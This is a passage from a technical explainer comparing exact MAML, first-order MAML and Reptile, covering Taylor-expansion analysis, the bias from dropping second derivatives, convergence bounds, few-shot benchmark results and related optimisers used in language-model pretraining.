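
With k minibatches, the i-th gradient contains one Hessian term for each of the i − 1 steps before it. First-order MAML uses only the last gradient, which has k − 1 such terms. Exact MAML adds another k − 1 from the Jacobians. Reptile sums all k gradients, so it has 0 + 1 + … + (k − 1) = k(k − 1)/2 Hessian terms.

| Method | Inner steps | Coefficient of AvgGrad | Coefficient of AvgGradInner | AvgGradInner relative to AvgGrad |
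|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact MAML | k − 1 | 1 | −2(k − 1)α | −2(k − 1)α |
| First-order MAML | k − 1 | 1 | −(k − 1)α | −(k − 1)α |
| Reptile | k | k | −k(k − 1)α/2 | −(k − 1)α/2 |

Here k counts all gradients, including the final one. In both versions of MAML the final gradient is the outer gradient, so they take only k − 1 inner steps. If every method takes K inner steps, the relative weights are −2Kα, −Kα and −(K − 1)α/2, which for K = 5 are −10α, −5α and −2α.

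The second version of the paper had plus signs in the formulas for general k, which contradicted its own result for k = 2. The current version has minus signs throughout.

According to these formulas, a larger step size or a longer inner loop always gives AvgGradInner more weight, but the expansion is accurate only when αk is small. The one-weight model shows how quickly the expansion becomes inaccurate as αk grows. The model has curvature 1 and the same loss at every step, so AvgGrad and AvgGradInner both equal the gradient at the starting weight. The table gives each method's outer gradient after ten inner steps, as a multiple of that gradient.

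| | α = 0.01, true value | α = 0.01, expansion | α = 0.1, true value | α = 0.1, expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact MAML | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.12 | −1.00 |
| First-order MAML | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Reptile | 9.56 | 9.55 | 6.51 | 5.50 |

At the larger step size, the expansion gives the wrong direction for exact MAML's gradient and a zero gradient for first-order MAML. In a real network, αk times the curvature has to be small for the expansion to be accurate, and this condition fails first in the directions of highest curvature.

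### A geometric explanation

Nichol and colleagues also offer a second argument, which they say readers should take much less seriously. A large network can usually solve a task with many different settings of its weights. Call the set of these settings W_τ, and look for starting weights that are close to the solution set of every task:

minimise over φ: E_τ [ ½ D(φ, W_τ)² ]

D is the Euclidean distance from φ to the nearest point of the set. The gradient of the squared term is φ minus that nearest point, so a gradient step moves φ part of the way towards it. Reptile makes the same update, but uses the weights after k steps of training in place of the nearest solution.

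Nichol and colleagues argue that the average loss and the average distance to the tasks' solution sets have different minimisers in general. Many settings of the weights minimise the average loss, including, in the sine-wave problem, every setting that makes the network output zero. Typically only one of these also minimises the average distance to the solution sets. This is their reply to the possible objection that, in simple cases, repeated steps towards each task's solutions lead to the same point whether k is 1 or larger, which would make Reptile no better than joint training.

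The argument assumes that training ends near the closest solution, which gradient descent does not guarantee. It does not require αk to be small, so unlike the Taylor expansion, it applies to long inner loops. The next section covers where Reptile converges when tasks differ in curvature.

### Accuracy on few-shot benchmarks

Nichol and colleagues tested Reptile on MiniImagenet and on Omniglot, the set of handwritten characters, with the same architectures and data preparation as Finn and colleagues. They used Adam in the inner loop and plain gradient descent in the outer loop. For each new task, the network trained for 50 steps on one or five labelled examples per class and then classified new images.

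Batch normalisation makes the methods hard to compare. It rescales the network's intermediate values using the average over a batch, so if the batch contains all the test images of a task, information leaks from one test image to another. Finn and colleagues evaluated MAML this way. Nichol and colleagues report Reptile's results both with and without this leak. The table gives the percentage of images each method classified correctly.

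| Benchmark | MAML, shared | First-order MAML, shared | Reptile, shared | Reptile, not shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniImagenet, 5 classes, 1 example | 48.70 | 48.07 | 49.97 | 47.07 |
| MiniImagenet, 5 classes, 5 examples | 63.11 | 63.15 | 65.99 | 62.74 |
| Omniglot, 5 classes, 1 example | 98.7 | 98.3 | 97.68 | 95.39 |
| Omniglot, 5 classes, 5 examples | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.48 | 98.90 |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 1 example | 95.8 | 89.4 | 89.43 | 88.14 |
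| Omniglot, 20 classes, 5 examples | 98.9 | 97.9 | 97.12 | 96.65 |

Accounts of first-order MAML usually cite the first row, where dropping the second derivatives lowered accuracy by 0.63 percentage points. The margin of error was about 1.8 points for each method, so the experiment could not have detected a small loss. Accounts often omit the fifth row, where, with 20 characters and one example of each, first-order MAML was wrong 10.6% of the time and exact MAML 4.2%. The margins were half a point or less, so chance does not explain the gap. Nichol and colleagues produced the first-order figures on Omniglot with the settings Finn and colleagues chose for exact MAML, and tuning might have narrowed the gap. But Reptile, with its own settings, was almost exactly as accurate as first-order MAML.

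Reptile's lead on MiniImagenet also needs qualifying, because the method uses more examples per class during meta-training than at test time. Jamal, Wang and Gong (2021) point this out in *A Lazy Approach to Long-Horizon Gradient-Based Meta-Learning*. Nichol and colleagues trained on 15 examples per class even for the benchmark with only one example per class at test time.

Jamal and colleagues also list results for MAML without sharing between test images. On MiniImagenet with one example, exact MAML reached 46.21%, first-order MAML 45.53% and Reptile 47.07%. On TieredImageNet, another benchmark of photographs, exact MAML beat first-order MAML by 1.5 to 2.5 points in all four comparisons, with one or five examples and with or without sharing. Each accuracy has a margin of error of 1.7 to 1.8 points, so these gaps are comparable to the margins or somewhat larger.

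The gap between exact and first-order MAML does not always widen on harder problems. When Jamal and colleagues raised the number of TieredImageNet classes to 50, with five examples of each, the two versions were within 0.1 points of each other, at just under 18% accuracy. Their own method, which allows many more inner steps, reached 19.7%, so short inner loops may have limited both versions of MAML.

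### Which gradients help, and from which examples

The expansion predicts that g_1 alone should achieve little and that later gradients should help more. Nichol and colleagues tested this on Omniglot with five classes and five examples per class. They took up to four inner steps on non-overlapping minibatches and used different combinations of g_1, g_2, g_3 and g_4 as the outer gradient. Both loops used plain gradient descent. When they combined several gradients, they tried both the sum and the average, because summing also makes the outer step longer.

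Using only g_1, which amounts to joint training, was ineffective. OpenAI explains that the tasks assign labels to characters at random, so no starting weights can classify them before training on examples, and joint training has nothing to learn. With two gradients, Reptile (g_1 + g_2) did noticeably worse than first-order MAML (g_2). This fits the expansion, which gives AvgGradInner half as much relative weight in Reptile as in first-order MAML.

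All combinations improved as the number of minibatches grew, and Reptile's sums improved more than the last gradient alone. The coefficients do not explain Reptile's larger improvement, because the relative weight of AvgGradInner grows twice as fast in first-order MAML as in Reptile. OpenAI attributes the faster learning to the fact that a sum of gradients over several minibatches has lower variance than a single gradient.

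The accuracy of first-order MAML also depends on which examples supply the final gradient. In what Nichol and colleagues call separate-tail first-order MAML, the last minibatch comes from examples that the inner loop has not used, as in Finn and colleagues' version. In the shared-tail version, it comes from the same pool as the earlier minibatches. With minibatches of 25 that cycled through the pool, the shared-tail version performed well for up to four inner iterations. Its accuracy dropped at five, because the last minibatch repeated examples from an earlier one. Drawing the minibatches at random made the decline more gradual. Accuracy also dropped when Nichol and colleagues kept four iterations and raised the batch size above 25, which forces an overlap. Neither separate-tail first-order MAML nor Reptile lost accuracy.

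Nichol and colleagues suggest that the shared-tail gradient does badly because, after a few steps on an example, the gradient on that example no longer contains much useful information. They ruled out the possibility that the outer steps were too short because the shared-tail gradient is smaller, since a wide range of outer step sizes all did equally badly. The expansion gives a related reason. If both minibatches are the same, the Hessian term becomes H_1G_1, which is half the gradient of |G_1|². The outer loop then increases the length of the gradient on examples the network has already seen, which does not help it on new ones. Reptile avoids the collapse because its sum also includes gradients from before the overlap.

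Momentum similarly makes minibatches less separate, since each gradient also affects later steps. Nichol and colleagues turned momentum off in the inner Adam optimiser because it lowered performance in all their experiments.

### Where joint training is enough

Nichol and colleagues also tried Reptile in reinforcement learning, where joint training was already a strong baseline, and reported only negative results.

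*On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Mandi, Abbeel and James, 2022) confirmed this on larger problems. In one experiment, agents trained on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels of a video game and then fine-tuned on 20 new levels. Agents that had trained jointly on all the training levels learned the new ones faster than Reptile agents and reached higher scores. In another, a simulated robot arm trained on ten tasks and then had to learn an eleventh, and joint training and Reptile did equally well.

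Mandi and colleagues chose tasks that an agent can tell apart from a single observation, so one network can in principle learn all of them without adapting. With the sine waves, however, an input x does not indicate which wave the network should produce. Reptile helps most in cases like this, because joint training averages over incompatible answers.

A result from control engineering fits this pattern. *Learning to Adapt* (2026) uses Reptile to train controllers for an inverted pendulum and a drone whose physical properties vary. In the drone test, the mass and moments of inertia were 1.5 times their nominal values, a change that a controller cannot determine from the drone's current position and speed. In one comparison, the Reptile controller was stable after five adaptation steps, and standard training had not matched it after 20. In another, the Reptile controller needed ten steps to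 reach a level of performance that training on that specific system reached after about 50. A controller trained by ordinary transfer and fine-tuning was still below that level after more than 50 steps.

### Uses since 2025

Few-shot classification with small networks is now mostly of historical interest. Large language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) concludes that this has replaced gradient-based meta-learning as their main way of adapting to new tasks quickly. *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models via Low-Rank Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* (2025) identifies a remaining use for meta-learning in personalisation, where many users with similar interests each have only a little data and the developer wants to change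 the weights.

Reptile is still useful when a program has to train a new network for every input. Zinovev and Sorokin (2026), in *Meta-Initialization of Implicit Neural Representations to Accelerate Deformable Medical Image Registration*, align pairs of brain scans by training a small network for each pair. The network takes a position in one scan and outputs how far to shift it to match the other. With 364 training pairs and 20 inner Adam steps, Reptile found starting weights that aligned 49 new pairs better than random starting weights did from the first iterations. This advantage shrank during training and had nearly disappeared by the end of the 1,500 iterations.

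Reptile's meta-training took 45 hours. A rival method trains most of the network's layers jointly on all pairs, with a separate output layer for each pair, and then reuses the shared layers. It took 40 minutes and came close to Reptile's results. Zinovev and Sorokin caution that the two methods had very different computing budgets, so Reptile's small lead may come from the extra training.

Reptile also works when the inner loop has no usable derivative. In *Meta Inverse Prompting for Video Generative Models*, Jung and Jeong (2026) look for a text prompt from which a video generator can reproduce a given video. At each inner step, a model that takes in images and text proposes several prompts, the generator makes a video from each, and the program picks the prompt whose video is closest to the target. It then adjusts trainable vectors, called the "soft prompt", to make the model more likely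 to produce the chosen text. Unrolling this loop is impractical because the choice among written prompts is discrete and generating the videos takes a lot of compute, but Reptile uses only the values of the soft prompt before and after the loop.

On real videos, the method scored 0.833 on a measure of similarity to the target, compared with 0.805 for repeatedly refining a caption and 0.798 for a plain caption. Jung and Jeong's main comparison does not include a soft prompt trained jointly on all videos, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from Reptile.

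### The same update in large-scale pretraining

Reptile's most widely used relatives today train on only one task. The Lookahead optimiser keeps a slow copy of the weights, trains a fast copy for K steps, moves the slow copy part of the way towards the fast one, and restarts the fast copy from there. This is Reptile's update applied to ordinary training. In *SNOO*, Kallusky, Nandavanam and colleagues (2025) add Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the previous outer steps into the next. They pretrained language models with up to 10²³ arithmetic operations, and estimate that AdamW, a standard optimiser, would need 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation to reach the same loss.

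On a model with 120 million weights, this optimiser also did better than Lookahead. Kallusky and colleagues therefore attribute the gain mainly to the momentum rather than the displacement update. Their result is good evidence that displacements can serve as gradients at large scale, but it does not test whether AvgGradInner contributes anything.

DiLoCo, a method for training one model across several data centres, trains many copies separately, each on its own stream of data. It averages their displacements, and an outer optimiser applies the average to the shared weights. The formula is the same as for Reptile with several tasks per outer step. Nichol and colleagues had already noted that their batched version matched an older algorithm for distributed training. In DiLoCo, the separate inner steps are a drawback accepted to reduce communication. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026),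 in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, note that for a fixed amount of training data, adding copies makes the final model worse, and find that how much worse depends strongly on the inner optimiser.

*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) uses Reptile to align gradients. It trains models with 99 million to 6 billion weights on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) of each. Every 500 batches, the program resets the weights to a point a tenth of the way from their earlier values to their current ones. This adds negligible computation. Some runs also use replay, which mixes old text into each new batch.

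The 560-million-weight model averaged 65.4 on three benchmarks with Reptile alone, 66.4 with 25% replay and 67.5 with both. Training on all three languages together gave 67.3. The 6-billion-weight model scored 76.8 with both methods, compared with 72.6 for training on all languages together. At 1 billion weights, combining the methods did not substantially improve the average. In a longer test with five languages, the model trained with Reptile but without replay forgot much more as the number of languages grew.

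The expansion suggests one reason Reptile alone is weak. Reptile increases the inner product between the gradients of minibatches in the same inner loop. Without replay, those minibatches all come from the new language, so nothing pushes their gradients to agree with those of the old languages. *Sequential Reptile* (2021) addresses the same limitation in multilingual training by drawing successive inner minibatches from different tasks, which aligns gradients between tasks instead of within one.

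However, the expansion is unreliable for 500 inner steps with AdamW, because it assumes plain gradient descent and a small αk. Moving only a tenth of the way also keeps the weights close to their old values, which could by itself reduce forgetting. But the models with Reptile and replay learned the new languages better than those with replay alone, which slower movement would not obviously cause.

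## When the first-order gradient is accurate, and the bias it leaves

Dropping the second derivatives changes each task's outer gradient by an amount that depends on the curvature of the inner loss. It also changes each task's weight in the average over tasks, so outer training converges to a different point.

### A bound on the error

For one task, the exact gradient is Pg, where P = (I − αH_0) ⋯ (I − αH_{K−1}) is the product of the inner-step Jacobians and g is the outer gradient at the adapted weights. First-order MAML uses g, so its error is (P − I)g.

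Let ‖H‖ be the largest curvature, upward or downward, that the inner loss has in any direction at any of the inner weights. In the expansion of P, a term with l Hessians has norm at most (α‖H‖)^l. By the binomial theorem, all the terms other than I together have norm at most (1 + α‖H‖)^K − 1, so

‖(P − I)g‖ ≤ [(1 + α‖H‖)^K − 1] ‖g‖

When αK‖H‖ is small, the factor in brackets is close to αK‖H‖. At αK‖H‖ = 0.1 the error is at most 10.5% of the length of g, but at αK‖H‖ = 1 it can reach 172%.

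Zhang and colleagues prove this bound and show that it cannot be improved in general, because a loss that curves downwards equally in every direction attains it. A convex loss never curves downwards. If the inner loss is convex and α is at most 1/‖H‖, the factor falls to

1 − (1 − α‖H‖)^K

which never exceeds 1. With five inner steps and α‖H‖ = 0.25, the general bound is 205% and the convex one 76%. Convexity is a realistic assumption when the inner loop trains only the last layer of a network, but not when it trains all of them.

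These percentages are relative to g, and the exact gradient can be much shorter than g. In the one-weight model with ten steps of size 0.1, the error is 65% of g but 187% of the exact gradient.

An error below 100% of g guarantees that the two gradients are less than 90° apart, so a small enough outer step with the first-order gradient still lowers the loss on that task. At an error of 76%, their cosine similarity is at least 0.64, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

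The error is proportional to g, so it vanishes if the outer loss is flat at the adapted weights. For the same reason, stopping the gradient is exact in min–max problems whose inner loop runs to convergence.

### Flat and steep directions

When the inner loss is quadratic, the Hessian is constant, so we can treat each direction of curvature h separately. The exact gradient multiplies the component of g in that direction by (1 − αh)^K, while first-order MAML multiplies it by 1.

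| αh | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.50 | −0.03 | 0.001 |

The first-order gradient is accurate in flat directions and too large in steep ones.

If αh is between 1 and 2, each inner step overshoots the minimum, although the inner loop still converges. After an odd number of steps, the weights are on the opposite side of the minimum from where they started, and the first-order gradient has the wrong sign. Suppose the curvature is 15, α is 0.1, and the starting weight is 1 above the minimum. One step takes it to 0.5 below, where the gradient is −7.5. First-order MAML therefore raises the starting weight, away from the minimum. The exact gradient multiplies −7.5 by 1 − αh, which is −0.5, to give 3.75, so it lowers the starting weight.

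Finn and colleagues suggested that second derivatives should be small because networks with ReLU activations are nearly linear. *An Interactive Introduction to Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* examines this argument for a squared-error loss, whose Hessian has two parts. The first contains the second derivatives of the network's output, and the second is a product of first derivatives. Near-linearity makes only the first part small. Even a perfectly linear model has curvature from the second, so the argument does not show that the dropped term is negligible.

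The same tutorial cites evidence that curvature is close to zero after training, though not necessarily at random initial weights. That makes the approximation more plausible late in training than at the start. Even then, a few directions of high curvature can make it inaccurate if g has a large component along them.

### Two tasks with different curvature

Averaging over tasks adds a bias that no single task shows. Take one weight θ and two equally likely tasks with losses

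L_1(θ) = ½ · 1 · (θ − 0)²

L_2(θ) = ½ · 9 · (θ − 1)²

The inner loop takes one step of size α = 0.1, and each task uses the same loss for the inner and outer objectives. On the first task, the step moves θ to 0.9θ, a tenth of the way to its target. On the second task, it moves θ nine tenths of the way, leaving a distance of 0.1(θ − 1).

Joint training ignores the inner step. It settles where the ordinary gradients cancel:

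θ + 9(θ − 1) = 0, so θ = 0.9

First-order MAML takes the gradients at the adapted weights, which are 1 · 0.9θ and 9 · 0.1(θ − 1):

0.9θ + 0.9(θ − 1) = 0, so θ = 0.5

Exact MAML also multiplies each gradient by its task's inner-step Jacobian, 0.9 for the first task and 0.1 for the second:

0.81θ + 0.09(θ − 1) = 0, so θ = 0.1

Reptile with two inner steps uses the displacements (1 − 0.9²)θ = 0.19θ and (1 − 0.1²)(θ − 1) = 0.99(θ − 1), which cancel at about θ = 0.84. If Reptile runs each task to convergence, the displacements are θ and θ − 1, which cancel at θ = 0.5.

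The summed loss after one adaptation step is ½(0.9θ)² + 4.5(0.1(θ − 1))².

| Method | Weight on task 1 | Weight on task 2 | Settles at | Summed loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.3285 |
| Reptile, two steps | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.2862 |
| Reptile, run to convergence | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1125 |
| First-order MAML | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1125 |
| Exact MAML | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.0405 |

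First-order MAML removes most of joint training's excess loss, but its loss is still nearly three times the minimum.

More outer training does not remove this bias. At θ = 0.5 the two first-order gradients are 0.45 and −0.45, which cancel, so the outer loop stops there whatever its step size. The exact gradient of the summed loss there is 0.36. Between 0.1 and 0.5 the exact and first-order methods move in opposite directions. If training began at the best starting weight, first-order MAML would move away from it.

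For each task alone, the first-order and exact gradients have the same sign in this example, and both are zero only at that task's target. The bias arises because the exact method shrinks the two tasks' gradients by different factors before adding them. If both tasks had the same curvature, the factors would be equal, and both versions of MAML would settle at the same point.

*A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (Chayti and Jaggi, 2024) describes the bias of first-order MAML as irreducible and that of Reptile as unclear in general. On quadratics, Reptile's bias is easy to calculate. A task with curvature c gets the weight 1 − (1 − αc)^K, so a longer inner loop moves Reptile from joint training towards equal weights. If αc is below 1 for every task, Reptile never gives the flatter task the larger weight, so it cannot get from 0.5 to 0.1 in this example.

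The size of first-order MAML's bias depends strongly on the inner step size:

| α | α × largest curvature | First-order MAML settles at | Exact MAML settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.892 | 0.884 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.839 | 0.751 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 0.12 | 1.08 | −4.5 | 0.069 |
| 0.15 | 1.35 | does not settle | 0.604 |

At α = 0.12 the inner step slightly overshoots on the second task, whose first-order weight becomes negative. First-order MAML then converges to −4.5, where the summed loss after adaptation is 8.7, compared with 0.31 for joint training. Above about α = 0.122 the outer loop diverges. The inner loop is stable up to α = 0.22, so a stable inner loop does not guarantee a usable first-order gradient.

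A second inner step moves first-order MAML's starting weight from 0.5 to 0.1, where exact MAML settles with one step. On quadratics, first-order MAML with 2K inner steps always settles where exact MAML does with K, because both weight a task by c(1 − αc)^{2K}. If the network also takes two steps when it is used, the summed loss is 0.0036 from the first-order starting weight and 0.00045 from the exact one. The absolute gap between the losses has become small, but their ratio has grown from about 3 to 8.

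### Easy and hard tasks

In the example, exact MAML favours the task that the inner loop solves slowly. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2022), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, derive the same behaviour for linear regression with many weights. They call a task hard if gradient descent converges slowly on it, which here means its loss has low curvature.

If Σ is the curvature matrix of a task, joint training weights that task's solution by Σ. With plenty of adaptation examples, exact MAML weights it by Σ(I − αΣ)². Joint training therefore produces a starting point close to the solutions of the easy tasks, which need the least help, while exact MAML produces one close to the solutions of the hard tasks. Collins and colleagues do not analyse first-order MAML, but the calculation above gives it the weight Σ(I − αΣ), which is between the other two.

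They then ask how much exact MAML gains over joint training. Let R be the distance between the average solution of the easy tasks and that of the hard tasks, scaled for the number of weights, and let r_H be the variance of the hard tasks' solutions. When the hard tasks are much harder than the easy ones, joint training's excess loss after adaptation is about

1 + R²/r_H

times that of exact MAML. The excess is measured against the best possible weights for each task. In one simulated case where the hard tasks had a fifth of the easy tasks' curvature, the ratio was about 3.

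The gain disappears if all tasks are equally hard, or if the hard tasks' solutions are widely scattered or close to the easy tasks' solutions. It also disappears if the loss on the hard tasks is almost flat, because any starting weights then give a low loss on them. The result requires enough adaptation examples relative to the number of weights.

In the two-task example with α at or below 0.1, the loss of first-order MAML lies between those of joint training and exact MAML. This suggests that the bias matters little when those two losses are close. Large differences in curvature make the inner loop more useful, but they also increase the bias.

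### What the convergence theory guarantees

*On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar, 2019) gave the first convergence guarantees for MAML and its first-order version on nonconvex losses. The analysis covers one inner step and assumes that each task's loss has curvature of at most L and a Hessian that changes at a limited rate. σ bounds the root-mean-square difference between the tasks' gradients and their mean, and σ̃ does the same for the gradients of single examples within a task.

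Each outer step uses B tasks, with D_in examples per task for the inner step and D_o for the outer gradient. If α is at most 1/(10L) and B is at least 20, first-order MAML finds starting weights at which the expected length of the exact outer gradient is at most

O( √[ σ²(α²L² + 1/B) + σ̃²/(B·D_o) + σ̃²/D_in ] ) + ε

for any ε between 0 and 1. O(·) hides a constant factor. For exact MAML, Fallah and colleagues allow α up to 1/(6L) and obtain the same expression without α²L². Larger batches shrink every other term under the root, so exact MAML can reach any accuracy, while the guarantee for first-order MAML stops at a floor of O(ασL). With large enough batches, it reaches that floor within O(Δ/(α²σ²L)) outer steps, where Δ is the initial outer objective minus its minimum.

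The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it does not by itself prove that first-order MAML gets stuck. Fallah and colleagues show this by solving the case of convex quadratic tasks, where the two methods settle at different points even with exact gradients and every task in every outer step. The two-task example is an instance of their formula, but its step size of 0.1 exceeds the theorem's maximum, which would be 1/90 here. At α = 0.01, which is below that maximum, the two methods settle only 0.008 apart.

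They also ran both methods on a small matrix factorisation problem. With exact gradients and all 20 tasks in each outer step, first-order MAML levelled off at a higher error than exact MAML. With noisy gradients and similar tasks, the two methods performed practically the same, but the gap returned when the tasks differed more.

The remaining gradient has no upper limit that holds for all problems. Likhosherstov, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Debiasing a First-order Heuristic for Approximate Bi-level Optimization*, prove that for any number D there is a problem on which first-order training keeps the expected squared length of the exact gradient above D, even as the outer step size shrinks to zero. Their construction needs only one weight and two equally likely tasks with convex losses. In the quadratic example, for instance, moving the second target from 1 to 100 raises the exact gradient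 at first-order MAML's resting point from 0.36 to 36. This does not contradict Fallah and colleagues, because σ grows as well.

A different objective makes first-order MAML look less like a faulty version of exact MAML. Mishchenko, Hanzely and Richtárik (2023), in *Convergence of First-Order Algorithms for Meta-Learning with Moreau Envelopes*, consider

F_τ(φ) = min over z of [ L_τ(z) + ‖z − φ‖²/(2α) ]

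which is low if there are good weights z for task τ close to φ. This function is called the Moreau envelope of the loss. If α is small enough relative to the curvature, its gradient is ∇L_τ(z*), where z* is the minimising z, and contains no Hessian. At the minimum z* = φ − α∇L_τ(z*), which resembles an inner step except that the gradient is taken at the end of the step. First-order MAML takes an ordinary step and uses the gradient there. Mishchenko and colleagues show that its error as a gradient of F_τ is at most (αL)² times the length of the true gradient.

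For small steps, the averaged Moreau envelope describes first-order MAML better than the usual objective does. In the two-task example with α = 0.01, the envelope has its minimum at 0.893, while first-order MAML settles at 0.892 and exact MAML at 0.884. At α = 0.1 the description fails, because the minimum is at 0.84 and first-order MAML settles at 0.5. Mishchenko and colleagues prove convergence only to the neighbourhood of a solution. In their version with several inner steps, every step starts again from φ, so the result does not cover an ordinary inner loop.

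*Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning* (Charles, 2021) generalises the idea of a substitute objective by showing that, on quadratic models, a broad family of methods with local inner steps is equivalent to ordinary first-order optimisation of a surrogate loss. The learning rates control a trade-off between how well this surrogate matches the true loss and how easy it is to optimise. A larger bias can therefore come with faster convergence, which matters if training ends before the outer loop converges.

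### Measured agreement and accuracy

Sanu and colleagues measured hypergradients on a test problem with two outer and two inner variables, small enough to have a formula for the true hypergradient. At each of 225 outer points, they ran the inner loop from 100 random starts and compared the true hypergradient with two estimates, one from full unrolling and one from their pseudo-first-order rule, which drops the Hessians but keeps the mixed derivatives.

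With short inner loops, both estimates pointed in nearly the right direction. As the inner loop grew longer, their cosine similarity with the true hypergradient fell, and their norms grew to several orders of magnitude above the true value. The pseudo-first-order estimate was more stable. Sanu and colleagues attribute the growth partly to the product of inner-step Jacobians, which disappears when the Hessians are dropped. For example, a factor of 1.1 per step becomes 2.6 after 10 steps and almost 14,000 after 100.

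The test problem is prone to such growth. Its inner loss contains the tangent of an inner variable, so the curvature rises without limit near the edge of the permitted range. The inner loss is also not convex for some values of the outer variables.

The true hypergradient in this experiment assumes a fully solved inner problem, whereas unrolling K steps targets the gradient of a K-step objective, so the two can differ without either being wrong. The pseudo-first-order rule also differs from first-order MAML's identity rule, which would keep only the direct term in this problem. The experiment is evidence that Hessian products can make long inner loops unstable, but it does not measure the error of first-order MAML.

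Shortening the inner loop introduces a separate error, called short-horizon bias. Sanu and colleagues found that stopping early shifts the apparent best value of the outer variable, and that the shift vanishes with enough steps. They therefore begin with one or two inner steps and add more when progress stalls, up to ten. The bias does not arise in few-shot learning if the inner loop runs for the same K steps that the network will get in use.

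Clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, also limits the effect of instability, so instability is not always a reason to drop the Hessians. Chayti and Jaggi show that the MAML objective can curve more sharply where its gradient is longer, which justifies smaller steps there.

Zhang and colleagues stopped meta-training at 20,000 outer steps and compared the methods' few-shot classification accuracies. All methods used the standard settings, with five inner steps for MAML.

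| Benchmark, 5 classes | Exact MAML | First-order MAML | Reptile |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniImagenet, 1 example | 46.50 | 44.57 | 42.11 |
| MiniImagenet, 5 examples | 64.23 | 62.97 | 61.07 |
| TieredImageNet, 1 example | 47.03 | 43.53 | 45.06 |
| TieredImageNet, 5 examples | 65.12 | 63.31 | 61.27 |

First-order MAML trailed by 1.3 to 3.5 percentage points, more than the 0.63 points in the usual MiniImagenet comparison. Zhang and colleagues stopped training early on purpose, because errors in the gradient slow convergence. The gaps in the table therefore reflect both slower learning and bias, and longer training might have narrowed them.

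Comparing methods after the same number of outer steps favours the exact gradient, because each of its steps takes more computation. Likhosherstov and colleagues instead gave every method the same number of gradient and Hessian-vector product evaluations. The inner loop took ten steps, and each class had one example.

| Benchmark | Exact | First-order | Reptile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, 20 classes | 19.9 | 21.3 | 18.5 |
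| CIFAR100, 30 classes | 13.8 | 12.6 | 11.0 |
| Omniglot, 30 classes | 91.6 | 89.3 | 83.1 |
| Omniglot, 40 classes | 87.5 | 84.9 | 78.2 |

The first-order gradient did better than the exact gradient once and worse three times, even though the comparison favored it. The exact method saved memory by recomputing every inner state from the beginning, which took 66 evaluations per task, compared with 11 for the first-order method. Storing the ten inner states would have reduced the exact method's evaluations to 21 per task and allowed about three times as many exact outer steps.

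### Why a biased gradient can win

The first-order gradient is most likely to do well when the program can only estimate the Hessian from noisy samples. *ES-MAML* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2019) studies this case in reinforcement learning. It randomly perturbs the agent's weights and estimates gradients and Hessians from the resulting total rewards.

Song and colleagues trained one version with the estimated Hessian term and one without it on two tasks. A simulated four-legged robot that had to walk forwards or backwards learned faster without the term. In an exploration task with four corners, the version with the term did slightly better, but the error bars were large. The researchers suggest that the Hessian estimate was too noisy to help on the easier walking task, but that the noise may have encouraged exploration in the other.

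Estimating the Hessian term can introduce more error than dropping it. Suppose that, along one direction, the true curvature is h and an unbiased estimate of it has standard deviation s. After one inner step, the exact gradient is (1 − αh)g, so the first-order gradient g is off by α|h||g|. Using the curvature estimate instead gives a typical error of αs|g|. Including the estimated Hessian term therefore reduces the error only if s is smaller than |h|.

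Averaging n independent estimates reduces the noise to αs|g|/√n but leaves the first-order error unchanged, so the noisy, unbiased gradient becomes better once n exceeds (s/h)². The first-order gradient can therefore be better for small batches or short training runs but worse later.

In Song and colleagues' method, s can be very large. They usually use 20 perturbations, while the Hessian has one dimension for each policy weight. Their formula gives a number that depends on the average reward, not the curvature, in any direction orthogonal to all 20 perturbations.

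They cite a related result for policy gradients, the more common approach in reinforcement learning. A biased, low-variance Hessian estimator produced better agents than an unbiased, high-variance one. They also note that the original MAML code for reinforcement learning estimated the second-order term incorrectly, so comparisons with that code do not test the exact gradient.

In supervised learning, by contrast, software computes the Hessian-vector product exactly for the examples that the inner step used, so the Jacobian contains no estimation error. Variation between tasks and minibatches still affects both versions of MAML.

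In the bound of Fallah and colleagues, the bias contributes σ²α²L² and task sampling contributes σ²/B, so the bias is larger only if B exceeds 1/(αL)². At αL = 0.1, the largest value their theorem allows, the threshold is 100 tasks per outer step. With fewer tasks, this variation, which is common to both methods, may be larger than the bias, though the threshold is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the bound hides constants. Having few examples per task has a similar effect, because the term σ̃²/D_in limits exact MAML too.

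Likhosherstov and colleagues compare bias and noise in a method that uses the first-order gradient in most steps and corrects it with an exact one at random intervals. Let D² be the mean squared difference between the two gradients and V² the mean squared length of the exact gradient, each maximised over the outer variable. With ten inner steps, and if gradients and Hessian-vector products take equal compute, the mixture is preferable by their formula to using exact gradients throughout when D² is below about 42% of V². The comparison again assumes that the exact method recomputes its inner states from scratch.

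### Checks before relying on the approximation

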